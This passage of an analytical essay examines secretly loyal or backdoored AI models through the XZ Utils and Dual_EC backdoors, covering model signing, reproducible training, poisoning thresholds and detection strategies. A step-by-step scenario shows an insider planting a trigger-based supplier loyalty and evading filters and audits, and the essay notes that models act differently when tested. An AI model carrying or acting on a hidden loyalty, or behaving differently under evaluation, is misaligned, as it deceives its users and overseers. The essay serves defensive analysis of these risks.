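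Someone else can also take over hidden access. Forethought worries about a password that removes all of a model's restrictions. A company might build one in for its own staff or for an intelligence agency, but anyone who stole it could use it. The password might also work on the models that monitor for attacks, if they had the same backdoor. The company could instead have the software around the model check for a digital signature, but intruders could replace the stored key with their own, much as the intruders at Juniper replaced *Q*.

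### Tracing a model to what went into it

Developers have started to sign models much as they sign software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a common format for these signatures, and NVIDIA uses it for every model it hosts in its catalogue. The signature covers a list of fingerprints, one for each file, including the weights and the settings. If anyone changes a file later, its fingerprint no longer matches. Signing matters because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it.

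As with Tan's releases, a valid signature gives no protection if an insider tampered with the model before the company signed it.

Operators also often quantise a model after the developer has signed it, which means they round its weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a 2026 paper on quantised models, is about the gap between the signed weights and the ones in use. XZ Utils had a similar gap between its public repository and its release archive. The gap should be easier to close for quantised models, because rounding is quick to repeat. A developer could publish the exact procedure and sign the rounded version as well.

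People who use a model over the internet never receive a file to check. An auditor could run the same prompt on the signed weights and the online service and compare the answers, but these can differ even without tampering, for example because of how many other requests the service is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes software that makes the answers identical every time. The first version cut the number of requests a system could handle by about 61 per cent, and a later one by about 34 per cent.

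Connecting the weights to the training data is harder. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes SLSA, a standard for recording who built a piece of ordinary software, with what instructions and from which components. OpenSSF (2025) planned to add the sources of training data to its signatures, and the signing project Sigstore calls trusted records of how a model was trained "a future step". Sharif's proposed internet standard would cover everything from the training data to each of the model's answers, but it is only a draft.

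Even a complete, signed record of the training data could be false. The signature shows who vouched for the record, but not that the company used that data and nothing else. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient cryptographic way to tie such a record to the finished model. Someone has to repeat the training to check the record.

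### Repeating a training run

Training a model twice on the same data usually gives slightly different weights, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The processors used for training add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and between types of processor.

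These rounding differences build up during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers retrained a small model with 150 million weights. Two runs differed from each other about as much as one of them differed from the original. An auditor who repeated a run like this and got different weights couldn't tell whether tampering or rounding was the cause.

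In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training text and the way the computer generates random numbers. They also published all the data from the main training run and a fingerprint of the model's state at each of about 81,000 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the fingerprints, which should match exactly but would differ if someone had used undeclared data in that step.

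One person can't feasibly replay the whole run, so the team wants many auditors to share the work. Suppose an insider slipped undeclared data into 250 of the steps. An auditor who replayed 1,000 steps at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one altered step. If the insider had altered only ten steps, the chance would be about 12 per cent. To rule out a small change, the auditors together would therefore have to replay nearly every step.

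The method made training about five times slower than standard software. Partly for this reason, the team trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model used, and their model did worse on standard tests. Hatta thinks fully reproducing a model with a trillion weights is unrealistic for most organisations at 2026 prices, and also suggests checking samples. Leading companies are unlikely to publish their training data, so they would have to let a trusted auditor do the checking.

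An exact replay shows that the declared data produced the model, but that data could still be poisoned. The auditors also have to trust the arithmetic software, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If it were compromised, every auditor who used it might reproduce the same tampered result. To guard against this, a second team could apply Wheeler's answer to Thompson's compiler by writing its own version of the software and checking that it gives the same fingerprints.

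### No source code and no clean copy

Training data is the closest thing a model has to source code, but nobody can read all of it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if an automatic filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker would need 250,000 of them instead of the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues. That would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the text used to train a very large model.

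The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiments. An outsider would find it much harder to publish 250,000 poisoned documents unnoticed, so such a filter would be well worth having. But it would not stop an insider who could add documents after the filtering.

Without a golden reference, a company can at best compare a model with an earlier version of it, which might already have been secretly loyal. If a model starts to favour one supplier after a particular round of training, the company knows which data to examine. But even a seriously flawed model may not stand out. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

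A model is also harder to repair than a program. Debian went back to a clean version of XZ Utils on the day Freund warned it. An AI company could also go back to its previous model, if it was sure that model was clean. But to keep the newer model's abilities, it would have to find weights saved before the tampering and repeat all the later training without the poisoned data. Further training of the compromised weights might leave the backdoor in place, as it did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

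Some damage could remain even then. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised model that plants security flaws in software for nine months, after which nobody can tell which of the programs it worked on are safe. Juniper's customers had a similar problem, because the update couldn't protect traffic that someone had already recorded.

### Is a loyalty harder to plant than a simple backdoor?

A broad loyalty would have to work in situations the attacker never thought of, so it seems harder to plant than a fixed response to one trigger. Lamerton and Roger's experiment also suggests this, since even their narrow loyalty took far more training examples than a fixed phrase did. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoning public text would be precise enough to plant a broad loyalty.

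The counterargument is that a large model has already learned most of what a sophisticated loyalty requires from its training text, including what the Chinese government wants and how spies, lobbyists and flatterers behave. An attacker would only have to make the model behave that way for a particular principal, which might take very little training. Banerjee and Aarne partly agree, writing that attackers might use the same poisoning technique for a simple backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty, and that the main difference is how capable the model is.

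Banerjee returned to the question in a May 2026 post, *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs*. An attacker's model might learn something broader than intended. For example, the attacker might want a model that quietly favours North Korea when users ask about sanctions, but get one that supports dictators in general, which people would notice. Banerjee sees little evidence that this would be a serious obstacle, and cites the experiments by Lamerton and Roger and by Draganov and colleagues. But one of Lamerton and Roger's models also encouraged supporters of other politicians, and the models Draganov and colleagues trained had only a preference.

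The loyalty also has to last. If an attacker plants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, three more months of training might remove it. Even a loyalty planted at the very end could be removed, because companies keep training their models after release. Banerjee therefore thinks the attacker would have to teach the model to resist later changes. He expects the work to be too difficult for one researcher, and thinks attackers will wait until AI systems can do most of it.

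The two sides may partly be talking about different things. It seems easy to get a model to act as somebody's agent for a while, but it is much less clear that anyone can make it do so reliably and discreetly through months of further training. More capable models will probably be better at acting as such an agent, and may also be better at resisting changes.

### What defenders have in their favour

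*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues) argues that the threat is serious because nobody can object to a loyalty they don't know about, and addressable because defenders can look for favouritism towards particular principals. It concludes that the problem needs technical solutions, but these are probably only part of the answer, since documents and interviews revealed so much about Dual_EC.

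Banerjee goes further and gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals by accident. Even so, secret loyalties could still be harder to find than a backdoor in ordinary software, because misalignment may be extremely hard to detect.

His most useful point is that defenders can list the likely principals. He estimates that about 25 are high-priority, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. If defenders include everyone with access to training systems, the list grows to between 500 and 2,000. Both lists are short enough to test, but if a test wrongly reported a loyalty for 1 per cent of the names, a list of 2,000 would produce about 20 false suspects, many of them the company's employees. An attacker could also make the model loyal to an obscure company or charity that nobody would think to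 list.

Banerjee also argues that a single attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading company, so governments could have models from different developers check one another's work. This seems right for insiders but is less convincing for poisoned public text, which several companies might train on. He also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, in which case its competitors' models might be too weak to check its work.

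If attackers use AI systems as researchers to plant a loyalty, they will have to tell the systems what to do. Banerjee therefore suggests monitoring what employees ask these systems, which should be easier than understanding everything the systems do. An attacker could try to split the job into harmless-looking requests, though Banerjee doubts this would be easy. The bigger problem is that executives, who are among his main worries, may be able to get around the monitoring.

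Catching an attacker may also prevent the next attempt, since the company can fire the person and the authorities can prosecute, whereas misalignment has no culprit to remove. But defenders have to identify the attacker first, and nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. An AI company at least knows who its employees are, although it might not know if they are also working for someone else.

Banerjee's remaining reason, which he calls weak, is that defenders who know how an attacker might plant a loyalty can plant one themselves and study what traces it leaves. Researchers already do this with model organisms, but it helps only if a real attacker uses a similar method.

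Defenders can also test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can make a thousand copies, ask each one the same question with a different politician's name in it, and start again with copies that have no memory of the test. This advantage may shrink as models improve, because they increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

Training can leave detailed records too, including the data used at each stage, the people who approved it and copies of the weights along the way. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep nearly all of this, but acknowledge that saving everything at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. Records also help only if the attacker can't edit them.

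### The XZ attack replayed inside an AI company

Suppose an engineer called Ines prepares training data at an AI company while secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. She wants the company's model to recommend a certain supplier whenever a document has a particular defence ministry's reference number on it. She goes through the same stages as Tan.

| Stage | What Tan did | What Ines does | Existing check | Likely result |
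|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building trust | Two years of useful patches | Two years of good work | Background check | Stops an invented person, but perhaps not a recruited one |
| Preparation | Changed the settings of an outside testing service | Gets one data source exempted from a filter | Review, largely by AI | Probably passes |
| Injection | Put a script only in the release archive | Puts extra examples only in the copy used for training | Data filters | Never see the extra examples |
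| Release | Signed the archive | Waits for the company to sign the weights | Audits and human approval | Probably passes |
| Use | Could have sent commands to servers | Relies on the reference number | Monitoring for dangerous requests | Probably passes |

The company starts with an advantage over XZ Utils because it can meet Ines and check her identity. An invented persona like Jia Tan would have trouble getting the job, but a real person with real qualifications might not, especially if the intelligence service recruited her after she was hired.

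To get the exemption, Ines says that the filter keeps rejecting harmless examples, which is believable because filters often do. An AI reviewer reads her change and finds nothing wrong with the code. If a human also has to approve the exemption, they may ask to see the rejected examples, so Ines makes sure they really are harmless.

Colleagues then review a clean set of examples. When Ines packages the data for the training computers, she adds a few thousand examples of her own. The company would catch her here if it compared the fingerprint of the reviewed data with that of the data used in training. The comparison takes little work and doesn't require anyone to understand the examples. But it needs a record that insiders like Ines can't alter, and in January 2026 Forethought suspected that the leading companies didn't keep one. Companies don't publish enough about their security for outsiders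 to know whether this has changed.

Ines could instead put her examples in the reviewed set, so that the fingerprints match, and try to make them look harmless. Draganov and colleagues got simple preferences past filters this way, but nobody has shown it would work for a loyalty as specific as hers. The company would be more likely to catch her if it forced her to take this route.

Before release, auditors test the model for hidden loyalties. They probably check for loyalty to major governments and the company's own executives, but have no reason to check for loyalty to one military supplier. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still make the important decisions about releasing models. In this case, those people would see good test results and approve the release. The company's signature on the compromised model would be valid, because the model did come from the company.

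Nobody would notice a half-second delay, because a language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word whether or not a loyalty is affecting the answer. The only visible sign is the recommendation, which looks like ordinary advice. The ministry might become suspicious if it put the same question to models from two other companies and neither recommended the supplier. It could then ask the original model again without the reference number. If the recommendation changed, the ministry would have found the trigger, and good training records could lead investigators to Ines fairly quickly.

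Ines might not need to poison any data. Forethought also suspected that leading companies couldn't reliably stop someone from replacing a model in use with a different one. If so, she could secretly train her own copy and swap it in after the audit. This is the easiest attack to stop, because finished weights don't change. The company would only have to regularly compare the fingerprint of the model in use with the approved model's fingerprint, and make sure Ines couldn't change the approved fingerprint or the program that compares them.

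Now suppose the chief executive wants the loyalty. The reviewers and auditors all work for the executive, who can give a commercial reason for the new data and tell the auditors to focus on other risks. The fingerprints all match because the poisoned data is the official data. The company's own checks would then work only if an employee recognised what the examples were for and was willing to say so. Some of Juniper's engineers were concerned about Dual_EC in 2008, and Bloomberg reported their concerns thirteen years later.
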